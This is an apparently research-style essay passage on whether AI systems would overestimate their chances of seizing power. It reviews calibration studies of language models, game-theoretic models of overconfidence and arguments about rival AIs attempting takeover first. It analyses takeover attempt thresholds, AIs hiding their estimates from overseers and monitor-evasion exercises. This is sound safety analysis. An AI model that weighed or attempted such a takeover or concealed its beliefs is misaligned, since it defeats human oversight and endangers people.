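Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250. Overconfidence worsens the score. If 57 of 100 statements are true, a person who gives each of them a 90% chance scores 0.354, while one who gives each 57% scores 0.245. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. They had useful knowledge and were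 good at discrimination, meaning that the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were poor at calibration, because their stated probabilities did not match how often the statements were true.

The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. Professional experience did not remove the bias, which weakens the objection to using students, at least for quick judgements.

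Friedman also found that officials were too ready to accept whatever statement he put to them. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. If each side in a conflict asked only how likely it was to win, and both had this bias, their estimates would add up to 1.10, a belief gap of 0.10. That is too small to rule out a deal when the two sides would together lose the equivalent of 0.20 of the prize by fighting, but it could rule one out if other errors had already widened the gap.

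Friedman stresses that these surveys capture first impressions, and governments can deliberate for longer. Other researchers examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found underconfidence. A study of 199 American intelligence judgements on nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and better judgements later. Friedman also gave a random subset of his officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. The trained group still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%.

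### How often do states win the wars they start?

Surveys and games cannot reveal how often leaders misjudge a real war. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, approach the problem by counting how often the states that started wars went on to win them. They assume that states start wars intending to win, and they treat failure as a sign of miscalculation or misperception. Their data cover 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Initiators won 55% of them, with a steep decline over time:

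| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (part of the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

The percentages are averages from two databases that differ on some outcomes and on who started many of the wars. In one, the initiator is the state that took the first militarised action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly count the state that wanted to overturn the status quo as the initiator. Depending on the rule, initiators won between 38% and 53% of wars after 1900, and between 56% and 75% of earlier ones. The decline appears under every rule they tried, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

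Those who think leaders calculate well have also counted how often initiators win. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that initiators had won 42 of 58 wars, or 72%, and took this as evidence that wars are purposeful. In an earlier draft of *Is War Rational?*, Lindley found an overall rate of 62% and accepted that initiators had, on the whole, made decent bets.

Both arguments share a problem, which is that a win rate measures how wars turned out, not what leaders expected. A lost war, like a failed takeover attempt, may have been a sensible bet if peace looked bad enough. Many people argue that Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting a military victory, hoping the war would bring enough international pressure to recover lost territory. Lindley and Schildkraut answer that Sadat would still have preferred to win. That is surely true,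 but he could only choose between a risky war and the existing peace. A falling win rate could therefore mean that leaders' judgement has got worse, or that they have become willing to fight with a lower chance of winning. Lindley and Schildkraut doubt the second explanation but accept that the question is empirical.

The wars in the count are also an unusual sample. In very one-sided disputes, the weaker side may give way, so fewer easy victories become wars. The leaders who do attack may be the most optimistic of the many who considered it. Leaders also could not have predicted the results well from the balance of power alone. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won only 62% of the time, while other initiators won about half the time.

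To show that leaders were overconfident, a historian has to establish what they believed at the time, while already knowing how the war ended. Warnings that were lost among many other reports can look obvious after the disaster. The checklist in Lindley's draft therefore separates suspected misperceptions that contradicted the information available at the time from those that contradicted only what people learned later. Beliefs of the second kind may have been reasonable. The choice of cases also matters, and Lindley points out that the First World War, a favourite example, is an easy one for anybody who wants to blame misperception.

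The count of wars is weaker evidence of overconfidence than Friedman's survey, because Friedman could compare the probabilities that officials stated with the truth. But those officials were not deciding whether to fight.

### Why selection might favour overconfidence

If overconfidence leads to losing fights, one might expect evolution to remove it. Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, published in 2011, presents a model in which it spreads instead. Two individuals come across a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it:

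- If neither claims the resource, neither gains anything.
- If only one claims it, that one takes it without a fight.
- If both claim it, they fight. Each pays a cost c, and the stronger one takes the resource.

An individual makes a claim whenever it thinks it is stronger than its rival. It judges its rival's strength with some error, and in the simplest version the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by ε. It also adds a fixed bias, k, to its estimate of its own strength. A positive k means overconfidence, and a k of zero means no bias. Without errors or bias there would be no fights, because the weaker individual would always back down.

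If an individual's bias equals the perception error (k = ε), the two cancel out when it overrates its rival, and it claims the resource exactly when it really is stronger. When it underrates its rival, it claims the resource against anyone less than 2ε stronger than itself. It therefore never gives up a resource it could have won, but it loses some fights.

For a worked case, let the resource be worth 200 and a fight cost each side 100. Differences in strength follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. The rules of the model then give these average payoffs per encounter:

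| Individual | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 81 | 59 |
| Overconfident (k = ε) | 88 | 66 |

The overconfident individual does better than the unbiased one against either kind of rival. If successful types multiply, or others copy them, overconfidence will spread until everyone has it. Everyone then earns 66 per encounter, instead of the 81 they would earn if all were unbiased. Overconfidence spreads despite this loss because selection depends on how well individuals do relative to their rivals.

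Against an overconfident rival, the overconfident individual gets the resource 50% of the time and the unbiased one 40%. The overconfident individual also fights in 34% of encounters, compared with 22% for the unbiased one. Its extra resources add about 19 per encounter and its extra fights subtract about 12, so it does better overall. If the resource is worth only 100, the extra resources add about 10, the extra fights still subtract about 12, and the unbiased individual does better.

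For errors of a fixed size, as in this case, Johnson and Fowler find that an entirely overconfident population is the only stable outcome when r is more than 1.5 times c. When r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can be stable, and so can an unbiased population if the perception errors are small enough. When r is less than a third of c, overconfidence dies out and underconfident individuals can take over.

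They also simulated a version in which the errors follow a normal distribution, so that small errors are more common than large ones. Overconfidence prevails when r exceeds about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence prevails when r is lower. Unbiased judgement is stable only at that exact threshold. Greater uncertainty about rivals strengthens whichever bias the ratio of r to c favours, so the model predicts the most extreme overconfidence in valuable contests against poorly understood opponents. In the fixed-error version, however, a bias larger than ε is harmful, because it leads an individual into additional fights without gaining any more resources.

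*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) applied a similar idea to simulated states and found that overconfident states outperformed the others. In the human war game, however, the most confident players tended to finish worst. The results are compatible because, in the model, the value of overconfidence depends on the stakes. Johnson and Fowler suggest that humans may have acquired the bias when prizes were large relative to the losses from fighting, and kept it in settings such as modern war, where those losses have grown.

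### What the model requires

The individuals in the model claim a resource if they think they are stronger than their rival, without weighing its value against the losses from a fight. When the resource is valuable enough, claiming it is worthwhile even with a chance of winning below 50%, and overconfidence leads individuals to do so. An AI that compared its estimated chance of winning with its attempt threshold would already be taking the stakes into account, so it would gain nothing from an inflated estimate.

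Much of the advantage of overconfidence comes from stronger rivals who back down. An AI would not gain this way if its overseers reliably resisted.

The model's case for overconfidence requires many contests that losers survive. A biased type spreads because its gains over many encounters outweigh its losses, and a loser suffers a loss of c and carries on. If a failed takeover attempt led to permanent shutdown, c would have to include everything the AI could have had by staying quiet. Johnson and Fowler also examined fights that harm losers more than winners. When a winner's loss is only a fifth of a loser's, overconfidence spreads if r is more than about 0.45 times the loser's loss. An AI that stood to lose ten times as much from failure as it could gain from victory would have a ratio of 0.1, well inside the range where underconfidence spreads in the model.

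Training resembles Johnson and Fowler's model in some ways. It strengthens behaviour that scores well on average across many tasks, and a failed attempt often has little consequence beyond a missed reward. Training could therefore strengthen a tendency to try things that will probably fail. Takeover attempts are not among these tasks, so no AI has become overconfident by winning them. More plausibly, an AI would learn to overrate itself on tasks where failure mattered little, then carry the habit into a decision where failure was final, as Johnson and Fowler propose for humans and modern war.

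## How well AI systems predict their own success

If training teaches AI systems to overrate themselves, they should also be overconfident when predicting their success at ordinary tasks. Researchers have asked models how likely they are to succeed at programming, mathematics, trivia and debating, then compared the predictions with the results. They have not done this for anything that resembles a takeover.

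### Calibration and discrimination

The national security officials Friedman studied were good at discrimination (ranking likely events above unlikely ones) but poor at calibration (stating probabilities that match how often events happen). An AI can also have one skill without the other.

Suppose an AI faces ten tasks and will succeed at three. If it gives every task a 30% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which three it will complete. If it gives 90% to the three successes and 80% to the seven failures, it ranks the tasks perfectly but expects 8.3 successes instead of three.

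Suppose a task is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 50%. The AI that gives every task a 30% chance attempts none and misses three successes, while the AI that gives chances of 80% and 90% attempts them all and fails seven times. If the threshold were 85%, the overconfident AI would attempt only the three tasks at which it would succeed.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The standard measure of calibration in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and average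 the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The AI that always answers 30% has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The overconfident AI has a calibration error of 0.59 and an AUROC of 1.

### Betting on its own ability

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python programming tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one before trying. All the models were overconfident, even though they were told that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was the exception, as its more capable models were less overconfident and tended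 to distinguish the tasks better.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. If it declined, it earned nothing. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn $0.50 per offer. The model could see the results of the tasks it had already accepted and was instructed to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence.

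Only some models learned from this. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a great deal, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than all of them. Even the models that improved still predicted success more than half of the time. They became only slightly better at telling which contracts they would succeed at, so they earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts.

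Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. For each amount a model had won or lost so far, they looked for a cut-off in the estimated chance of success, above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such cut-offs accounted for nearly all of the decisions. The models therefore chose roughly rationally, but their estimates were too high. Someone who does not mind risk should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. A model that estimates its chance at 70% when the true chance is 40% will accept and lose 20 cents on average.

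An AI that attempts a task only when its estimated chance of success passes a threshold could make the same kind of mistake by applying a sensible rule to a wrong estimate. The experiment also supports using a model's stated probabilities as evidence of what it believes, because those probabilities predicted its actions.

All the models were risk-averse, which partly offset their overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 accepted the right number of contracts even though its estimates were still too high, because it accepted only at better than even odds. In later tests, Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral. If that holds for decisions with real stakes, risk aversion protects newer models less from their own inflated estimates.

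The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A model could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know a task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

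### Judging finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 harder software tasks, each requiring changes to several files. After a model wrote its solution, a separate copy of the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other copies estimated the chance of success before the work began, when they could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything.

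| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reviewing the solution | Discrimination before starting | Discrimination after reviewing | Discrimination when looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Reading the finished solution did not help them tell good work from bad, and may have made them worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution made the reviewing model more confident, and that it then stopped considering how hard the task was. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the solution failed.

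The last column of the table shows estimates from reviewers told to look for bugs first. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% under the ordinary instructions to 45% under the bug-finding ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for good solutions as for bad ones, and a statistical correction to its original estimates would have worked better. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to lower their estimates more for solutions that were wrong, but the sample is again too small to be certain.

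A second opinion from another model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A group of different AI systems considering a takeover attempt could likewise agree because they all made the same error.

Kaddour and colleagues also had copies of the models assess work in progress. The copies usually became less confident as the work went on, whereas the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, which judged their own work, became more confident. The copies' confidence fell nearly as much for work that would succeed as for work that would fail. An AI partway through a takeover attempt might therefore continue or give up for reasons that had little to do with how the attempt was going.

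### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The size of the error depends on the task's difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude Haiku 3 to GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Across all the questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

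Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death and estimates the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. For the one-year range, which is the hardest, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their estimates averaged 80.5%, but the correct probability was 92.0%.

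People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, including in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The simplest explanation for both people and AI systems is that confidence changes too little as difficulty changes.

If the effect applied to takeover attempts, an AI would overestimate its chances most when they were poor. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if it believed its chance of success was at least 15%. If its true chance was 9.6%, an accurate estimate would keep it from trying, but if it made the average error from the hardest LifeEval questions, it would believe its chance was 34.2% and go ahead. An AI far stronger than its overseers would underestimate its chances, but mistaking a 92% chance for 80% would rarely change its decision.

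The averages combine two kinds of model with very different results. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models with six ordinary chat models on LifeEval. The reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the chat models' average confidence was 66.5% against a true figure of 52.8%. The hard-easy effect was also about four times as strong in the chat models. This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that reasoning did not help. One likely explanation is that a model can work out a life expectancy from statistics it has seen, but has no such statistics on whether it will fix a particular piece of software. Predicting whether a takeover attempt will succeed is more like the software task.

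### Two debaters who both expect to win

None of these tasks involves an opponent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested models in debates that only one side could win. Ten models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

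Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing each other's arguments, and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. College debaters in an earlier study by other researchers estimated their chances at about 65%, a little lower than the models' opening average.

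A debater that gives itself a 0.729 chance of winning gives its opponent 0.271, while the opponent also gives itself 0.729, so the belief gap is 0.46. At the end of the debate, the gap is 0.67. With combined costs of fighting of 0.20, as in the earlier examples, either gap would rule out a deal.

Private information cannot explain the debaters' average confidence. A model might have good evidence that its own speech was unusually strong, but exactly half of all debaters win, whatever information each one has. For the same reason, the result does not depend on who judges the debates. This matters because Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted their own verdicts.

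The models were overconfident even against copies of themselves. When told that their opponent was equally capable, they estimated their chance of winning at 64.1% on average at the start and 75.2% at the end. When told that their chance was 50%, they started at 50.0%, but their estimates still rose to 57.1%, a belief gap of 0.14. Asking a model to consider how its opponent could win worked less well. Estimates rose only slightly, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but the belief gap at the end was still about 0.40.

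The debaters' estimates moved further apart during the debate, whereas Smith and Stam's model of war assumes that fighting brings two sides' estimates closer together. However, the debaters got no ruling between rounds, while an army that loses a battle usually knows it. A covert takeover attempt could resemble the debate, since the AI might get no clear sign of whether its overseers had noticed.

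The study provides limited evidence about takeovers. Both sides were AI systems, the models had to argue their assigned side, and they faced no penalty for a wrong estimate. The models are also old now.

### Is the error shrinking?

Some model families have become better calibrated on questions with known answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Among the larger Opus models, it rose from 0.124 for Opus 4.1 to 0.141 for Opus 4.5, then fell to 0.069 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 scored 0.067 at its standard setting, and the one person who took the test scored 0.053.

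Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident on average and right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find. Its most confident answers under that condition averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. It was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

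Some recent models underestimate their own performance. In preliminary tests in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its own scores, by more than 10 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its scores and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated theirs by about 20 points. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was less confident than its accuracy justified, GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far more overconfident. *AgentTime* also found that recent models mostly overestimate how long a task will take them, whereas people tend to underestimate it.

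A fixed test gets easier as models improve, and the hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones) would by itself then turn overconfidence into underconfidence. A shrinking error on the same questions is therefore weak evidence that models' self-assessment has improved. The evidence would be stronger if the error also shrank on tasks at the limit of the newest models' abilities.

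AI systems can still make large errors when predicting their own success. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each problem and then worked on them until 1 September, with several copies checking one another. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average predicted chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

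| Predicted chance | Problems | Average prediction | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities were far too high but still useful for ranking problems, with a discrimination score of 0.714. It solved 23.5% of the problems where it put its chance of success at 75% or more, and 7.1% of the rest. It often mistook a promising first step for a nearly complete proof. The problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. A takeover plan could fail in the same way if a step that looked like a detail turned out to be the hard part.

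Counting only the problems the model rates above 50% probably exaggerates its general overconfidence. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, those problems will include more of the overestimates. But an AI looking for an opportunity to seize power would select in much the same way, by comparing many plans and choosing the one that looked best. Even if its estimates were right on average across all plans, its estimate for the chosen one would tend to be too high.

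Smaller models are worse at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on such tasks, was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks. The other two models, which have about nine billion parameters each, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. All three models were more overconfident on the harder set, by 2 or 3 points.

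### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Developers could also train a model to state accurate probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as it worked through household tasks in a text-based game. At each step the model chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that it would eventually complete the task. The training reward included the term 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average value of this term is

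1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, the chance of success the model states. That term is smallest when c equals the true chance p, so honest reporting gives the highest average score. If the true chance is 0.25, a model that states 0.25 scores 0.81 on average, and one that states 0.60 scores 0.69.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, and its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An AI that stated a confidence of 0.057 at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but also no discrimination between successful and failed attempts.

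Discrimination also improved, but by less, rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 in the first three steps of an attempt. The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text-based game it did improve at this, but only early in an attempt.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate, much simpler program to predict whether a model had succeeded at a task. The program uses 48 features of a completed run, such as how the probabilities of the model's words changed from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the calibration error was 0.656 for the models' stated confidence and 0.031 for the program's predictions. A version trained on several kinds of task also gave the best-calibrated predictions on a kind it had not been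 trained on. But the program needs a completed run, so it could not be used to decide whether an AI should begin a task.

Ordinary training may make models overconfident. Michael and colleagues point out that if people prefer assistants that sound sure of themselves, training on human ratings will reward models for sounding sure. If training also rewards accurate confidence, the model's confidence will depend partly on which reward is stronger.

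### From benchmarks to a takeover

An AI attempting a takeover would be doing something new while people tried to stop it, and it could not rehearse the whole attempt or count on a second chance. No experiment combines these conditions.

The best reason to expect the results to carry over is that models from several companies have been overconfident in tasks as different as programming, mathematics and debating. Their overconfidence tends to grow as tasks get harder. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions also show that a model can usefully rank problems by its chance of solving them, even when nobody has solved them before.

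A takeover attempt would also consist partly of familiar work, such as writing software, finding security flaws and persuading people. Small errors in judging each task can compound into a large error about the whole attempt. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If each step has an 85% chance of success but the AI believes it is 95%, the plan has about a 20% chance of working, while the AI believes it has about a 60% chance.

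The methods that improved models' estimates mostly relied on repeated outcomes. Hathidara's model learned its success rate from many attempts, and Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts after the researchers told it how earlier ones had gone. An AI considering a takeover would have no such success rate to learn from, and a failed first attempt might leave it no chance to apply the lesson. This is a reason to doubt that good calibration on benchmarks would carry over to takeover decisions, but a much weaker reason to expect that overconfidence would disappear.

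Overconfidence might disappear for other reasons. An AI that knew it was in an unfamiliar situation might become cautious, and one facing permanent shutdown might think harder than one facing a $1 loss. There is only a little evidence for this. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, models were overconfident despite a warning that a mistake would have severe consequences, though they may not have believed it. The underconfidence of recent Claude models is more encouraging, but it was found on tasks where a wrong answer does little harm and developers can collect plenty of feedback.

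Opponents make this step even harder because overseers, unlike faulty software, might change their defences during an AI's attempt to get past them. The AI's estimate of its chances would then depend on how well it predicted their moves, which these experiments hardly measure. The debates come closest to measuring it, and in them the models grew more confident as they met resistance.

An AI also might not state its real estimate. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, when a model's private reasoning contained a number, it differed from the stated bet in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the set-up. Those models had little to gain from misleading anyone, but an AI considering a takeover attempt would have good reason to hide its estimate. Overseers therefore could not simply ask for the estimate and apply a correction.

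Discrimination seems more likely to carry over than calibration. An AI might be fairly good at choosing the most promising of several plans and still badly overestimate its chance of succeeding. That combination is dangerous because whether the AI attempts a plan depends on its estimated chance of success, and ranking the plans correctly doesn't lower an inflated estimate.

Barkan and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which models estimate their chances of slipping harmful code past a monitor in exercises. The model would face an opponent, and failure would mean getting caught. Researchers could still run the exercise thousands of times, so they would have to withhold the results from the model to learn how well it judges a first attempt.

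## The argument that an overconfident AI would act first

Even if most AI systems accurately judged their chances of taking over, the most overconfident one could make an attempt while the others waited. In *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, an essay posted on his blog and the forum LessWrong in August 2023, Peter McCluskey argues that the first serious attempt could happen this way.

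McCluskey imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives gradually. AI systems become smarter than any single human in most respects, through the same kinds of advances as in the previous decade and at no more than about five times the pace. There are at least as many different systems near the frontier as in 2023, and they are not much more averse to risk than people are. From there, the argument goes:

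- The leading AI systems differ widely in how well they judge their own abilities.
- Before any AI can take over the world, one will therefore wrongly believe that it can.
- On mildly pessimistic assumptions about the goals of the leading systems, that AI will want to take over.
- It will act on its belief, and so make its attempt before any of the others.

McCluskey expects this error because some skills are hard to practise. He compares the AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It might beat the US government at manipulating public opinion, because it could try things and see what worked. But fighting a war requires a model of what causes what, and the AI would have few chances to test that model beforehand. It might rely on less direct evidence, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build molecular machines.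 McCluskey adds that capability and good calibration are not closely correlated in humans. Friedman's surveys support this, since security officials were about as overconfident as the public.

McCluskey's gut reaction was that something like this has over a 10% chance of happening, given his assumptions about the speed of progress and the number of rival systems. Anyone who doubts those assumptions has reason to give a lower figure. The argument is limited to serious cases, in which an AI is strong enough to do real damage but too weak to win. One reader pointed out that Chaos-GPT, a chatbot-based agent instructed to dominate the world, already existed, but it posed no threat.

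### One large error among many AI systems

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a similar problem among people who mean well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the planet. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group to act too often when any member can act alone on its own judgement.

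In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, with a random error that is independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful and each agent has a probability p of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This can happen even if the agents are unbiased. Their estimates can be too low as often as too high, and almost exactly right on average. But whether anybody acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in larger groups.

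Suppose every AI has a true 0.20 chance of succeeding at a takeover and would attempt one if it believed its chance was above 0.30. If the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of just under 0.05, each AI has a 2% chance of an error large enough to make it act. The chance that at least one AI makes such an error is 9.6% among five systems and 64% among 50. The highest estimate averages 0.26 among five systems and 0.31 among 50. If AI systems also tend to overrate themselves, as most of those in the experiments did, each has a more than 2% chance of making a large enough error.

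This example also shows why McCluskey assumes gradual progress. With 50 systems, the highest estimate is about 0.11 above the truth on average, so it passes 0.30 when the true chance is about 0.19. If the true chance rises by 0.01 a month, the first attempt comes about 11 months before an accurate AI would act. If it rises by 0.10 a month, the difference is about one month, and overconfidence hardly affects who acts first. The accurate AI would probably fail too, since it acts at a 0.30 chance of success.

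### Why copies do not count separately

The 64% figure is correct only if the 50 systems make independent errors. Fifty copies of one model with the same evidence would either all err or all be right, so the chance that at least one errs would still be 2%.

Models from different developers may not make independent errors either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

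The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' reasoning had in common. Spiro measured the gap between each forecast and the outcome, so when something surprising happened, any two sensible forecasters would have been wrong in the same direction. The models are also old, but Kaddour and colleagues found that three newer ones mostly agreed in advance about which software tasks they would complete, and that their predictions were mostly wrong.

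The table shows the chance that at least one AI makes a large enough error when each has a 2% chance of doing so. The middle column assumes normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.77 between any two systems.

| Number of AI systems | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.5% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 14% | 2% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 25% | 2% |

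Real copies' judgements would be partly independent. One copy might be running experiments on its developer's servers while another answered customers' questions, so they would have different evidence and opportunities. Even in the same situation, two copies can reason differently by chance, so a model that considered a takeover in thousands of separate conversations might make the error in a few of them. The number of independent judgements would therefore be higher than the number of companies or models, but far lower than the number of running copies.

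Shared errors make a takeover attempt less likely, but they also mean that many systems could overrate their chances at once. Fifty copies that did so might attempt a takeover together, which would be more dangerous than an attempt by a single outlier.

An AI must also have hostile goals to make the attempt, and these may be shared too. Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if advanced AI systems are built in similar ways, whether the first is aligned with human goals will be highly correlated with whether later ones are. Suppose each of 50 systems had a separate 20% chance of being hostile and a separate 2% chance of a large error. The chance that at least one was both would be 18%. If instead there was a 20% chance that all of them were hostile and otherwise none were, that chance would fall to 13%. Both results are close to McCluskey's estimate,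 but only because of the numbers chosen; with five systems, the chance is about 2% in either case.

### Learning from the restraint of others

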